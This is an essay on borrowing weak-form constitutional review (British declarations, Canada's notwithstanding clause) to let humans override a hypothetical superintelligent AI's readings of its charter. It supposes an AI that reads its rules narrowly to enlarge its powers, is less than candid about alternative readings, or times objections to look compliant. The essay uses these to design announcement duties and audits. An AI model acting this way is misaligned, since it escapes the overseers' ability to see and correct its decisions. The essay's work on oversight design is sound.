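# Weak-form constitutional review and notwithstanding clauses as models for overriding a superintelligent AI

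## The question and the legal designs it borrows

In constitutional review, courts check legislation against a constitution or a bill of rights. In the United States, a court's interpretation of the constitution binds the legislature until the constitution is amended or the court changes its mind. Since 1982, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and several Australian jurisdictions have adopted a different arrangement, which lawyers call weak-form review. Courts say what protected rights require, but an ordinary legislature may lawfully decline to follow them. The best-known device of this kind is the notwithstanding clause of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (the Canadian Charter), which lets a legislature keep a law in force despite certain Charter rights.

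The same arrangement might govern a superintelligent AI, meaning an AI that far outperforms the best human experts in almost every field. A society might entrust such an AI, here called the steward, with large public decisions, such as how to contain an epidemic, and give it written rules, here called the charter. The charter's words will not settle every case, so somebody has to give a reading, a statement of what they require in the case at hand. If the steward's reading always prevails, the charter constrains the steward only as much as the steward thinks it does. But if officials can disregard any reading without notice or procedure, the charter protects nobody from them. Weak-form review is a middle course in which the steward gives its reading and a human body may set it aside by a formal public act, called an override.

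Constitutional drafters could mostly assume that legislators would readily disagree with a court, and that officials outside the court would carry out an override. Both are open questions for a steward. People might stop contesting an interpreter they believe wiser than themselves, and the steward would have to carry out the override itself. Little published work connects weak-form review with overriding a superintelligent AI. Scholars of weak-form review write about courts and legislatures, so applying their designs to a steward needs separate justification.

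### Why written rules need an interpreter

AI companies already train models on written principles. In one method, Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments steer further training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the criticising and the judging involve interpretation that nobody supervises. The training methods have no equivalent of a legal system's appeal courts, its precedent, or the legislatures and agencies that rewrite unclear rules.

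In their opening illustration, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a lift controller bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that holding them longer risked more harm than good. The rules were the same for both decisions, and each decision fits the First Law under some understanding of "harm".

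A single dialogue shows that rules of this kind can divide their readers, but not how often they do. To measure that, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 as plain duties ("Your response must ..."). They drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and asked five open-source models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether the chatbot's response complied with a given duty. The models judged 1,000 of the conversations against all 56 duties, and all 5,000 against the five duties they had disagreed on most.

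On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. On two rules the figure passed 85%: a duty to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and a duty to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This is a generous way of counting, since one dissenter in five is enough. The finer measure in the study is Shannon entropy,

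*D(s)* = −Σ *P(y)* log *P(y)*,

where *P(y)* is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y* in scenario *s*. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when all agree, about 0.72 when a panel of five splits four to one, and about 0.97 when it splits three to two.

Some of this disagreement is surely plain error by models that are small by current standards, and a superintelligent steward would not make those errors. A second experiment in the same study partly separates error from ambiguity. A single model applied each rule under twelve interpretive strategies, adapted from the canons that judges use to construe statutes. Although only the method varied, the average entropy on the five most divisive rules still ranged from 0.265 to 0.413. A more intelligent reader would follow each method more faithfully, but it would still have to choose one, and the rule's text doesn't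 specify which.

The study also compared narrow readings, which keep close to a rule's wording, with broad ones, which follow its purpose. Without instructions, all five models tended towards broad readings, most completely on a duty to "minimize existential risks for humanity" and a duty to support life, liberty and personal security. For a steward in an epidemic, those two duties conflict. Reading a task broadly, such as reducing risks to humanity, gives the AI more to do and more power, while reading a protection for liberty broadly reduces its power. A general tendency towards broad readings is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI will overreach.

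He and colleagues tried two remedies, and both helped. Telling the models which interpretive strategy to use generally reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the strategies worked. Having a model rewrite the five most divisive rules reduced average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations to between 0.016 and 0.096. But the rewriting also changed what one rule required. In the published list, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery becomes a weaker duty not to "promote or condone" them, although the paper's commentary describes the change in the opposite direction. The researchers also concede that consistent judgments need not match what the rulemaker intended.

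That concession matters more for a steward than for a panel of five models, because a single interpreter could apply one method with perfect consistency and still settle every doubtful clause in a way the people under it would reject. Better drafting and prescribed methods leave less to interpretation. For the questions that remain, weak-form review fixes in advance whose view prevails and by what procedure.

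### Strong-form and weak-form review

American law shows how much power a court gains from having the final say on what a constitution means. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Supreme Court called the federal courts "supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution" and inferred that legislatures must follow their interpretations. In *New Forms of Judicial Review and the Persistence of Rights*, Tushnet (2003) treats that case as the modern statement of strong-form review, in which the courts' interpretations are final and no ordinary law can revise them. He then traces the doctrine through a dispute about religion. In 1990 the Court had read the constitution as barring states from singling out religious practices, while leaving them free to enforce general laws that happened to burden religion. Congress thought this gave religion too little protection, and in 1993 it required states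 to have strong reasons even for those general laws. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) the Court refused to apply the new requirement to the states. It reasoned that Congress could enforce only the rights that the Court itself recognised, and that a law that "alters" the meaning of a right does not enforce it. Several justices disliked the 1990 interpretation, but none of them questioned that it was final.

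Tushnet bases the whole theory on that verb. A court that saw its role differently could have written that Congress had *specified* an open-ended guarantee reasonably, though not as the judges would have. Weak-form review builds this possibility into the constitution. *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, a later essay by Tushnet, defines both forms of review. Under strong-form review, courts determine in some detail what the constitution requires and order the political branches to comply. Under weak-form review, the legislature can re-examine what the courts have said in the ordinary course of its work and reject it through more-or-less ordinary legislation.

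A court in a weak-form system can still be assertive. In an article for the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2004), Tushnet imagines one that gives no weight to the legislature's opinion, strikes the statute down, and acknowledges in the same judgment that the legislature may reinstate it. Weak-form and strong-form systems differ in how easily the legislature can respond, which is a matter of degree. A court with full power to invalidate laws would still belong to a weak-form system if a simple majority could amend the constitution in one sitting. Requiring a two-thirds vote, or votes in successive sessions, would move the system towards the strong form. A charter that people could rewrite by simple majority would therefore already place the steward under something like weak-form review, even if its drafters had never thought of overrides. Conversely, an override with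 a high enough threshold would be practically impossible to use.

The weak form got its names around the turn of the century. In *Weak-Form Review*, Tushnet (2019) recalls that he and the constitutional scholar Stephen Gardbaum noticed something new in constitutional design, starting with the Canadian Charter. Gardbaum calls it the "new Commonwealth model", and his definition includes more than an override. *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (Gardbaum, 2013) lists four features that are each necessary and together sufficient: a codified bill of rights, a duty on the political branches to check bills against those rights before enacting them, some form of constitutional review by courts, and a legislative power to have the final word by ordinary majority vote. The legislature doesn't have to use this last power, and may let a judgment stand because the court has persuaded it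 or for no reason at all. By this measure, a regime that let people veto the steward's readings of the charter but didn't require them to consult it before they acted would have borrowed only part of the model.

Canada is near the judicial end of Gardbaum's spectrum. Its courts can invalidate a law that conflicts with the Canadian Charter. But section 33 of the Charter, reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature expressly declare that an Act operates notwithstanding section 2 or sections 7 to 15. The declaration lapses after at most five years, and the legislature may then re-enact it.

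Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 does not allow courts to strike down an Act of Parliament. Courts must interpret legislation compatibly with protected rights as far as possible. When they cannot, the higher courts may issue a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement of the conflict that leaves the law in force.

The two designs differ most when the legislature does not respond. After a Canadian judgment, the law stays invalid unless the legislature acts to restore it, whereas after a British declaration the law stays in operation, so Parliament has the final word by default, as Gardbaum observes. Tushnet notes that a slim majority that disagrees with a court may never get its response through a crowded legislative agenda, in which case the court's interpretation prevails even in a well-designed weak-form system. A steward that issued hundreds of readings would gain far more from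 a Canadian default than any court does, because no human assembly could take up more than a few of them.

Stephanopoulos (2005), in *The Case for the Legislative Override*, compares the designs by asking how several legal systems would treat two imaginary statutes. One makes it a federal crime to possess a weapon near a mosque. The other, the "National Security Act", lets the US President detain indefinitely anyone he deems a threat to the nation's safety. The table shows what would happen to the detention law in each system, as he described those systems in 2005.

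| System | What the courts do | How the legislature can keep or restore the law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably strike it down | Constitutional amendment |
| Britain before the Human Rights Act | Apply it | Nothing to restore |
| Britain today | Interpret it compatibly with rights if they can; otherwise declare it incompatible | The law stays in force, though convention expects Parliament to amend it |
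| New Zealand | Interpret it compatibly with rights if they can; otherwise apply it | The law stays in force |
| Germany | Strike it down if they find it unconstitutional | Constitutional amendment, unless the law violates an unamendable provision such as human dignity |
| Canada and Israel | Strike it down if they find it unconstitutional | A new majority vote to pass it "notwithstanding" the conflict |

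Weak-form review may not last as a distinct type. Tushnet argues in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law that if legislatures always accept what the courts say, the power to disagree becomes a formality and the system works like strong-form review. If they regularly disregard the courts, the system is hard to distinguish from the parliamentary supremacy it was meant to replace. With an AI steward, the first outcome looks more likely, because the steward would be much better informed than its overseers.

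Scholars also disagree about what a notwithstanding clause sets aside. According to *The Constrained Override*, a 2024 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, some Canadian scholars hold that a legislature invoking section 33 displaces the courts' review or their remedy, while others hold that it displaces the rights themselves. Tushnet regrets that the wording of section 33 tempts legislatures to announce that they are violating rights, when their better case is often that the court has interpreted those rights reasonably but mistakenly. An override of a steward, as defined above, follows Tushnet's preference, because the human body leaves the charter in place and rejects the steward's interpretation of it.

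### A ban on confinement, in an epidemic

Suppose the charter says "the steward shall not confine any person without consent or a court order," and its drafters had locked rooms in mind. If a dangerous epidemic then breaks out, three different disputes can arise over this clause.

In one case, the government wants to ban travel between cities and instructs the steward, which runs the transport system, to enforce the ban. The steward reads the clause as forbidding this, because a person who may not leave a city is confined there. The government's position is close to that of a Canadian government whose statute a court has struck down. On the model of section 33, the legislature would openly declare that the ban applies for a limited time despite the steward's reading. The fit is imperfect because, as Stephanopoulos explains, section 33 covers the Canadian Charter's rights to liberty and security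 but not its mobility rights. A Canadian legislature facing the same objection would first have to ask which right the court had relied on.

In another case, the legislature passes a quarantine law that lets health officers keep infected people at home without a court order. The steward declares that the law conflicts with the clause and does nothing more. Read strictly, the clause binds only the steward, so the steward can make such a declaration only if the charter also lets it judge human laws by the same standards. If the charter does, the British model fits well. The law stays in force and health officers keep enforcing it. The legislature doesn't need an override, because the steward hasn't blocked the law, and it can amend the law, defend it or ignore the declaration.

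The remaining dispute arises from the steward's own conduct. It decides to slow the epidemic with electronic travel limits, which stop passes from working at district boundaries and keep driverless cars off certain routes. It has considered the clause and interprets "confine" to mean physical detention, which doesn't include these limits. The government disagrees and wants the limits lifted.

Constitutional law has no close counterpart to this, because a court does not govern. When a court interprets a right narrowly, it leaves some other body free to act, and the legislature can usually restrain that body with an ordinary statute without contradicting the court. By contrast, the steward's narrow reading gives the steward itself more power. *City of Boerne* resembles the dispute in one respect, which is that Congress wanted people to have more protection than the Court's interpretation gave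 them, and lost. But the power to burden religious practice stayed with the states and did not pass to the judges. An executive agency that decides the extent of its own mandate is a closer comparison, but courts can check the agency's actions against the statute that authorises them, and the agency does not judge those challenges itself. The steward would fill both roles, because it acts under the charter and also interprets it.

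The travel ban and the electronic limits call for opposite kinds of override. An enabling override permits something the interpreter reads the charter as forbidding, as when the legislature lets the travel ban go ahead. A restraining override forbids something the AI reads the charter as letting it do, as when the legislature orders the steward to switch off the electronic limits. With a protective clause like this one, an enabling override removes a protection people would have had under the steward's reading, while a restraining override restores one that the reading denied them. Section 33 allows only enabling overrides.

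The difference affects how hard an override should be to use. Legal safeguards such as express wording and expiry dates are meant to stop a majority from stripping a minority of its rights, a risk that comes with enabling overrides. Applied to restraining overrides, the same safeguards would protect the steward's enlargement of its own powers. Restraining the steward can also do harm. If it is right about the epidemic, lifting its travel limits could kill people, and if the charter also obliged it to protect life, the order to lift them would reduce protection under one clause while increasing it under another. But even when a restraint is a mistake, humans still decide how much risk to bear, and they can let the steward resume the limits the next day.

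## Declaring a conflict without striking the law down

An interpreter can object to a law without stopping anyone from enforcing it, as the steward does with the quarantine law in the epidemic example. British judges gained this kind of power in October 2000, when the Human Rights Act came into force. The Act lets people rely in British courts on most of the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. The cases since then show how legislators respond when judges tell them that a law breaches a right but leave the remedy to them.

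### From bill to remedy

Section 19 requires the minister in charge of a bill to state, before its main debate in each House, either that they believe the bill is compatible with Convention rights or that they cannot say so but the government wishes to proceed. Ministers rarely make the second statement. They made it over the ban on political advertising in the Communications Act 2003, and judges in London and Strasbourg later upheld the ban. They made it again over the Illegal Migration Act 2023, and in 2024 a Northern Irish judge declared several of its core provisions incompatible.

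Once a bill has become law, section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read it compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible to do so". This duty covers statutes of any date, so a judge may have to find a new meaning in words that Parliament chose decades earlier. Under section 4, a court that finds no compatible reading "may" declare the incompatibility, so it can find a conflict and decline to declare it.

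A declaration has very little legal effect, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025). It does not bind even the parties to the case, and neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to respond. A claimant who wins a declaration remains subject to the law they challenged, and judges must keep applying it in other cases.

Suppose health officers rely on the steward for the list of infected people. If it declared the quarantine law incompatible and then stopped supplying the list, it would in practice have vetoed the law. To follow the British model, it would have to keep helping to enforce a law it had just criticised. If it read the charter as forbidding that help, the legislature would need an enabling override after all.

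British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament that conflicts with human rights, but they have more power over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Liberty, a campaign group, explains in *How the Human Rights Act works* that courts can strike down these rules unless the Act itself forces the conflict. Parliament has fully considered the Act, but not the rules. A charter could draw the same line, so that the steward had to give effect to a quarantine statute it thought incompatible but could refuse an official's unsupported order to lock someone up.

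Section 10 gives a government that accepts a declaration a faster way to change the law than passing a new statute. A minister who sees "compelling reasons" may amend the offending Act by a remedial order. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, has 60 sitting days to report on the proposal. Ministers can also use the power after the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules against the UK. The UK government's *Draft Human Rights Act 1998 (Remedial) Order 2026* would use it to amend section 9 of the Human Rights Act itself, allowing damages in a new set of circumstances, because the Strasbourg court had found a gap in the remedies available in Britain.

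Parliament has no matching procedure for disagreeing with the judges. The law stays the same whether Parliament rejects their reading or never discusses it. By contrast, a formal override of a steward's reading would show that somebody had considered the reading and rejected it.

### Sixty-three declarations

Courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and the end of July 2025. The table shows their outcomes, regrouped from the Ministry of Justice's count.

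| Outcome by 31 July 2025 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned the declaration | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the provision | 5 |
| Ministers amended the law by remedial order | 11 |
| Other legislation addressed the conflict | 16 |
| A mixture of measures addressed it | 1 |
| The government had proposed a remedial order | 6 |
| The government was considering its response | 7 |
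| An appeal was still possible | 4 |

Of the 50 declarations that have survived appeal or still might, the government regards 33 as fully addressed. Of the other 17, nine concern a single statute on the Northern Ireland Troubles and three concern the Illegal Migration Act. The oldest declaration still under consideration dates from May 2021. The ministry has no category for declarations that Parliament considered and rejected.

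Appeal courts overturned more than a fifth of all declarations. In February 2024, for example, the High Court considered a law that let some people who had committed murder as children apply for a review of their minimum term, but excluded anyone sentenced after turning 18. It declared the exclusion incompatible with the rights to liberty and equal treatment. Thirteen months later the Court of Appeal found the law compatible and set the declaration aside. If Parliament had acted at once, it would have changed the law to fit a reading that more senior judges later rejected. Leaving a law in force gives other judges time to correct a mistake. A steward with no appeal body above it would lack that check, and only the people it was criticising could officially disagree with it.

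Even a declaration that ministers accept may take years to produce a new law. The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 offered conditional immunity from prosecution to people who cooperated with a new commission investigating the violence. In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared the immunity incompatible with the right to life and the ban on torture. It also refused to apply the immunity provisions, relying on a post-Brexit agreement with the European Union that takes precedence over ordinary statutes. The government elected that July dropped the appeal against the declarations but contested the refusal. In *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon* (2026), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the agreement did not require judges to set the provisions aside. The declarations still stood, but they could not stop the provisions from operating. A commentator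 in the New Law Journal observed that the court recognised the rights in full but limited their immediate domestic effect.

Parliament was still working on a replacement almost three years after the first declarations. The Northern Ireland Office's *Bill to deliver truth for victims and better protections for veterans* (2026) announced the Lords' second-reading debate for 2 December 2026. Ministers had also proposed a remedial order as a stopgap, arguing that the matter was urgent. In *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the government was not acting with that urgency.

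### The Belmarsh detainees and the prisoners' vote

The best-known declaration came in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely and without charge if he suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. The government had formally suspended part of the Convention's right to liberty to allow this. It held several of the detainees in Belmarsh prison in London.

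Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the challenge, and eight ruled against the government. Most of the eight accepted that an emergency existed but rejected the government's choice of people to detain. The power did not reach British citizens suspected of the same things, and if the government could manage the threat from citizens without detaining them, it had not shown why it needed to detain foreigners. The judges quashed the order suspending the right to liberty and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention.

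Their ruling did not release anyone. Most of the men stayed in custody for about three more months, until Parliament let the power lapse and passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005. The new Act introduced control orders, which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on meetings. These orders applied to citizens and foreigners alike, so Parliament ended the discrimination partly by making citizens liable to restrictions too. The declaration identified the problem but left Parliament to choose the remedy. Many of the detainees' supporters disliked the one it chose, which led to years of further litigation.

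British law barred nearly all convicted prisoners from voting while they were in prison. In *Hirst v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that such a general ban, applied regardless of the offence or the length of the sentence, breached the right to free elections. A Scottish court followed that ruling in *Smith v Scott* (2007) and declared the ban incompatible with that right. It could have tried to read exceptions into the statute, but there were many ways to decide which prisoners should vote, and the judges thought Parliament should choose among them.

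Governments of both main parties then consulted, delayed and published a draft bill that was never passed. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. When prisoners came back to court in 2013, the UK Supreme Court refused to repeat the declaration because Parliament already had one to consider. The government eventually offered modest administrative changes, chiefly to make clear that prisoners on temporary release could vote. In December 2018 the European governments that supervise compliance with Strasbourg judgments accepted these changes, although the general ban is still in the statute. This is the only declaration in the Ministry of Justice's list that was addressed by a mixture of measures.

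Parliament cared more about the point the judges corrected in the prisoner voting case than in the Belmarsh case. After the Belmarsh ruling, ministers still wanted to control terrorist suspects, and they found a way to do so that met the main objection. On prisoner voting, most MPs wanted the ban itself. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that judges seldom declare a conflict over something a majority firmly wants to keep.

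### New Zealand makes the government answer

New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 did not mention declarations of inconsistency, so judges had to develop them. In 2010 Parliament extended a voting ban on prisoners serving three years or more to all sentenced prisoners. Arthur Taylor, a prisoner, challenged the change, and in 2015 the High Court declared it inconsistent with the right to vote. The Supreme Court upheld the power to make such declarations in 2018, by three votes to two. In 2020 Parliament restored the vote to prisoners serving less than three years, but in 2025 a later government introduced a bill to bring back the complete ban.

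The litigation also showed that nobody in Parliament had to take any notice of a declaration. A 2022 statute now requires the Attorney-General to report a declaration to Parliament within six sitting days of its becoming final. The responsible minister must present the government's response within six months, but the government doesn't have to agree with the declaration.

A case about the voting age tested the new procedure within months. In *Make It 16 v Attorney-General* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a minimum age of 18 discriminated against people aged 16 and 17, whom the Bill of Rights Act protects from age discrimination. The Attorney-General had not tried to justify the limit, and the court declared it inconsistent with the Act. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised a bill to lower the age, but changing it for parliamentary elections required three-quarters of MPs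 or a referendum, and the main opposition party opposed the change. Her successor dropped that plan in 2023 and introduced a bill covering only local elections. The coalition that took office after that year's election withdrew the bill, and the voting age stayed at 18.

The duty to respond made the government take a public position, and voters could hold it to account for that. But under the three-quarters rule, a simple majority of MPs who agreed with the court could not have changed the law. Anyone designing a procedure for a steward's declarations would need to check that the body receiving them has the power to act on them as well as to reject them.

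### Whether declarations are weak only on paper

In *What's So Weak About "Weak-Form Review"?* (2015), the constitutional scholar Aileen Kavanagh argued that the label misdescribes the British system. She pointed out that governments almost always act on declarations and that section 3 gives judges a powerful tool even without declarations. In her view, we learn little from a government's legal freedom to ignore the courts if using it would be very damaging politically. Gardbaum defended the distinction in a reply in the same journal; his model requires only that the legislature have the final word, not that it use it.

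Kavanagh's description of British practice fits the figures well, except on prisoner voting. But the figures don't show why governments comply. One reason to be careful with them is that judges choose when to make declarations. In *Nicklinson* (2014), on assisted suicide, five of nine Supreme Court judges thought they had the power to declare the law incompatible, but only two would have used it. The other three preferred to let Parliament consider the matter first. A court that holds back where it expects resistance will have a better record of compliance. A steward that could predict legislators' reactions could produce an excellent record by making declarations only on points they were ready to concede.

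The other reason is that a claimant who wins a declaration but no remedy can take the case to the court in Strasbourg, and the treaty obliges the United Kingdom to implement a judgment against it. British ministers who ignore a declaration therefore risk a binding judgment on the same point. As the Ministry of Justice describes, governments submit action plans to the Committee of Ministers, on which every member state sits, and a case stays open until the committee is satisfied. This supervision can be slow. In July 2025 the committee still had open a group of British cases that began with judgments from 2001, and it spent 13 years on prisoners' voting rights. But it keeps an issue under review after domestic politicians have lost interest.

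New Zealand is a rough comparison, because it has declarations but no regional court behind them. One of its two declarations on voting led to a partial change that a later government set out to reverse, and the other led to no change. That is consistent with the view that pressure from the Strasbourg court explains much of Britain's response to declarations. But two cases about elections prove little, and Britain resisted on prisoner voting despite sustained pressure from that court. A British withdrawal from the Convention would be a better test. Chris Philp, the Conservative opposition's home affairs spokesman, called for repeal of the Human Rights Act in May 2025, as The Independent reported in *Plans to tighten rules on 'when and how' human rights migration cases*, and by November 2026 he was arguing for leaving the Convention. The government remains committed to the Convention and its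 court, although it wants the Convention to "evolve".

A steward would have no equivalent of the Strasbourg court above it. This would immediately weaken its declarations, since officials could ignore them without fear of a binding judgment later. That may be an advantage for people worried about an AI's influence over government. But the Strasbourg court also restrains British judges. In the Troubles case, the Supreme Court said that domestic courts should not take the Convention further than Strasbourg's own principles allow. Without an independent interpreter of the charter, nobody could tell officials that the steward was reading a clause too broadly. If officials complied anyway because they trusted its judgment, its declarations would be strong in practice but without the appeals and outside supervision that accompany that strength in Britain.

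### How a court can change a law and declare nothing

When judges make a declaration, they alert Parliament to a conflict, but section 3 often lets them resolve one without doing so. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), Juan Godin-Mendoza had lived for many years with his male partner, the protected tenant of a London flat. When his partner died, the landlord tried to recover the flat. The Rent Act 1977 let such a tenancy pass to a surviving spouse or to a person who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband". Five years earlier, the House of Lords had held that these words did not cover same-sex couples.

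This time the judges reached the opposite result. They found that the old reading discriminated against gay couples in the enjoyment of their homes, and they read the phrase as though it said "as *if they were* his or her wife or husband". Lord Nicholls explained that section 3 could require a court to depart from the meaning Parliament had intended, even where the wording was clear, but that the court must not contradict a fundamental feature of the statute. Lord Millett agreed that the law discriminated but dissented on the remedy, because he thought his colleagues were amending the Act, which Parliament should do.

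Reinterpretation let Godin-Mendoza keep the tenancy, which a declaration could not have done. Claimants therefore have good reason to ask for a reinterpretation under section 3 first, and Lord Steyn called section 3 the main remedy and a declaration a last resort. Until Parliament acts, a declaration leaves the old law in force, while a reinterpretation gives it a new meaning. In that respect *Ghaidan* put Parliament in the position of a Canadian legislature after a defeat in court. Parliament could have restored the old rule by statute, but it would have had to notice the change, find time for a bill and win a vote.

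Such changes are also harder to count. The Ministry of Justice lists every declaration but publishes no comparable list of section 3 readings. In 2021, the Independent Human Rights Act Review recommended that the government start keeping a database of these readings.

British politicians have tried several ways to limit this power. A 2022 bill would have repealed the Human Rights Act and dropped section 3, but the government abandoned it the following year. The Illegal Migration Act switched section 3 off for its own provisions and left section 4 in place. When the Northern Irish judge found conflicts in that Act, he could not reinterpret it to remove them, so he openly declared them instead.

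The Immigration and Asylum Bill of 2026 instead sets out how judges must interpret a right. Article 8 of the Convention protects family life, and according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2026), the bill defines a person's family life as "normally limited to their core cohabiting family". The bill passed the Commons by 290 votes to 94, as Quinn reported in *Mahmood's immigration crackdown clears Commons despite Labour backbench rebellion*, and went on to the Lords. It also revises the list of public-interest considerations that Parliament enacted in 2014, requiring judges to give "no weight" to some factors that were previously to be given "little".

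Rowe (2026), in *Requalifying Article 8*, doubts that this will have the intended effect. He argues that the bill does not require courts to decide Article 8 cases differently, and that the 2014 version of the same technique did not move them in the direction ministers wanted. He does expect the bill to succeed in the narrower aim of reversing Supreme Court decisions that read the 2014 changes as giving foreign nationals new rights.

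If Rowe is right, legislators control an interpreter better by rejecting a particular reading than by telling it to weigh considerations differently. The same would probably hold for a steward. If people told the steward to give less weight to its own convenience when it reads the word "confine", it would still have to decide what counts as convenience and how much less is enough. An order stating that "confine" includes electronic limits on travel would leave it much less to decide. But people can reject a reading only if they know what it is.

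### A duty to announce readings

The judges in *Ghaidan* published their reasons, along with a dissent that explained what was wrong with them, but an AI can settle the meaning of its rules without writing anything down. If the steward decides that "confine" means physical detention, people may learn of it only when their travel passes stop working at a district boundary, and even then they won't see the interpretation behind the restriction. They might blame a fault in the system or assume the charter had always allowed it.

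For any rule about overriding the steward's readings to work, a charter would have to require the steward to announce them, because nobody can override a reading they haven't heard of. The British cases suggest this only by analogy, since courts there already give reasons routinely and nobody has had to make Parliament's power to reply depend on a duty to give them.

An announcement about the electronic limits would need to quote the clause and state both the meaning the steward had adopted and the plausible meaning it had rejected. It would also have to list the measures that depended on the choice, so that officials could see what would change if they disagreed. British ministers can declare a bill compatible under section 19 without giving a reason. If the steward likewise only certified its own compliance, its overseers would have no reasoning to contest.

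Almost any action under a written rule involves some interpretation, so the steward could not announce every one. The disagreement among He and colleagues' models suggests that a duty to announce every arguable application would bury the important readings among thousands of trivial ones. A workable rule might require an announcement whenever another plausible reading would have led the steward to act differently, with priority for readings that enlarge its own powers. The electronic travel limits meet both conditions.

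However, the steward would apply that test to itself, and it could be wrong or less than candid about which alternatives were plausible. Auditors would need access to decisions it had not announced. They could give a sample of these to a panel of other interpreters, human or machine, and measure how much the panel disagreed. Wide disagreement over a case the steward had treated as obvious would be a sign that it had settled a contested question without saying so. The method is imperfect, since weaker interpreters sometimes disagree by mistake, but it doesn't depend on the steward's account of its reasoning.

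Drafters would also have to adapt the British default. It protects the legislature's quarantine law, but in the dispute over the electronic limits the measure already in operation is the steward's. If the charter left existing measures in place until somebody objected, the steward's reading would prevail whenever officials were busy or failed to understand the announcement. To protect human decisions in both cases, the charter would have to provide that if officials did nothing, the legislature's law would stay in force but the steward's measure would end after a fixed period. In an epidemic the steward might need to impose the limits within hours, before any official could study its reading. It would therefore have to publish that reading when the limits took effect, and the period would start then.

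## Overriding the interpreter by statute: Canada's section 33

In Canada, unlike in Britain, a law that judges find violates protected rights loses its force unless a legislature passes it again under section 33 of the Charter. Canadian governments have invoked section 33, or introduced bills to do so, 26 times since 1982, counting a mass override by Quebec as one use. Their record is the best available evidence of how elected bodies behave when a simple majority can overrule an interpreter.

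### The 1981 bargain

Pierre Trudeau, then prime minister, wanted Canada to take control of its own constitution, which only the British Parliament could amend, and to add a bill of rights that judges would enforce. Several provincial premiers feared that judges would take over decisions that belonged to legislatures. An override was a familiar compromise. Brosseau, Dodsworth and colleagues note in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (2024) that the federal Bill of Rights of 1960 and similar statutes in three provinces already contained one. Saskatchewan proposed another for the new Charter in the summer of 1980.

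The idea made little progress until September 1981, when the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Trudeau could lawfully ask Britain for the changes on his own, but that constitutional convention required substantial support from the provinces. He met the premiers again in November. When the talks deadlocked, the federal justice minister, Jean Chrétien, and the attorneys general of Ontario and Saskatchewan worked out a deal that officials completed overnight, without Quebec. Legislatures would be able to override legal rights, equality rights and fundamental freedoms such as religion and expression. Trudeau agreed to let them override the fundamental freedoms only if every override expired after five years. On 5 November every government except Quebec's signed the deal.

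The signatories disagreed about what the power was for. Chrétien called it a "safety valve" for correcting "absurd situations" and thought legislatures would hardly ever use it in a controversial case. Allan Blakeney, the premier of Saskatchewan, expected legislatures to override court decisions that affected a province's basic social institutions. Alberta's premier, Peter Lougheed, told his legislature in 1983 that the power went "far beyond" miscarriages of justice and covered major questions of public policy. People who condemn frequent use as a betrayal of the bargain are relying on Chrétien's account, which differs from that of the premiers who had insisted on the clause.

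### What a legislature has to do

To invoke section 33, a government puts a declaration into a bill, listing the sections of the Canadian Charter to be overridden, and the legislature passes the bill by an ordinary majority. The law then operates as it would without those sections. A minister cannot override them by regulation, and a court will not infer an override from a statute's general wording.

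In June 1982 Quebec's government re-enacted every existing Quebec statute with the same standard declaration, in protest against the settlement it had refused to sign. It then put one in every new law until 1985. The declarations listed all the sections that a legislature can override but did not explain why any particular law needed protection. Quebec's Court of Appeal held that this wording was not specific enough.

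The Supreme Court disagreed in *Ford v Quebec* (1988), in which several businesses challenged a law requiring commercial signs to be in French only. The court held that section 33 lays down "requirements of form only". A legislature need only give the numbers of the sections it is overriding. It does not have to explain how the law might breach them or why the breach is worthwhile, partly because it may be unable to predict which rights a challenger will rely on. But the court also held that an override cannot work retroactively. Quebec had tried to backdate its protection to April 1982, when the Charter took effect, and the judges allowed it only from the date of the overriding Act.

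Billingsley (2002), in *Section 33: The Charter's Sleeping Giant*, observes that a government can satisfy these requirements by burying a declaration in a long statute. Even some defenders of the clause think the court required too little. An essay in Policy Options calls Quebec's blanket override an abuse and argues that the judges were wrong to uphold it.

The rule against retroactive overrides would be worth keeping for an AI steward. Suppose the steward refused in March to enforce a travel ban, and the legislature overrode its interpretation in April. A retroactive override would turn the March refusal into a breach of duty. If the steward's designers penalised it for such breaches, it would learn not to object to anything a legislature might later permit.

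### From protest to disuse to habit

The table lists the main uses of section 33 and what the courts had already decided when each legislature acted.

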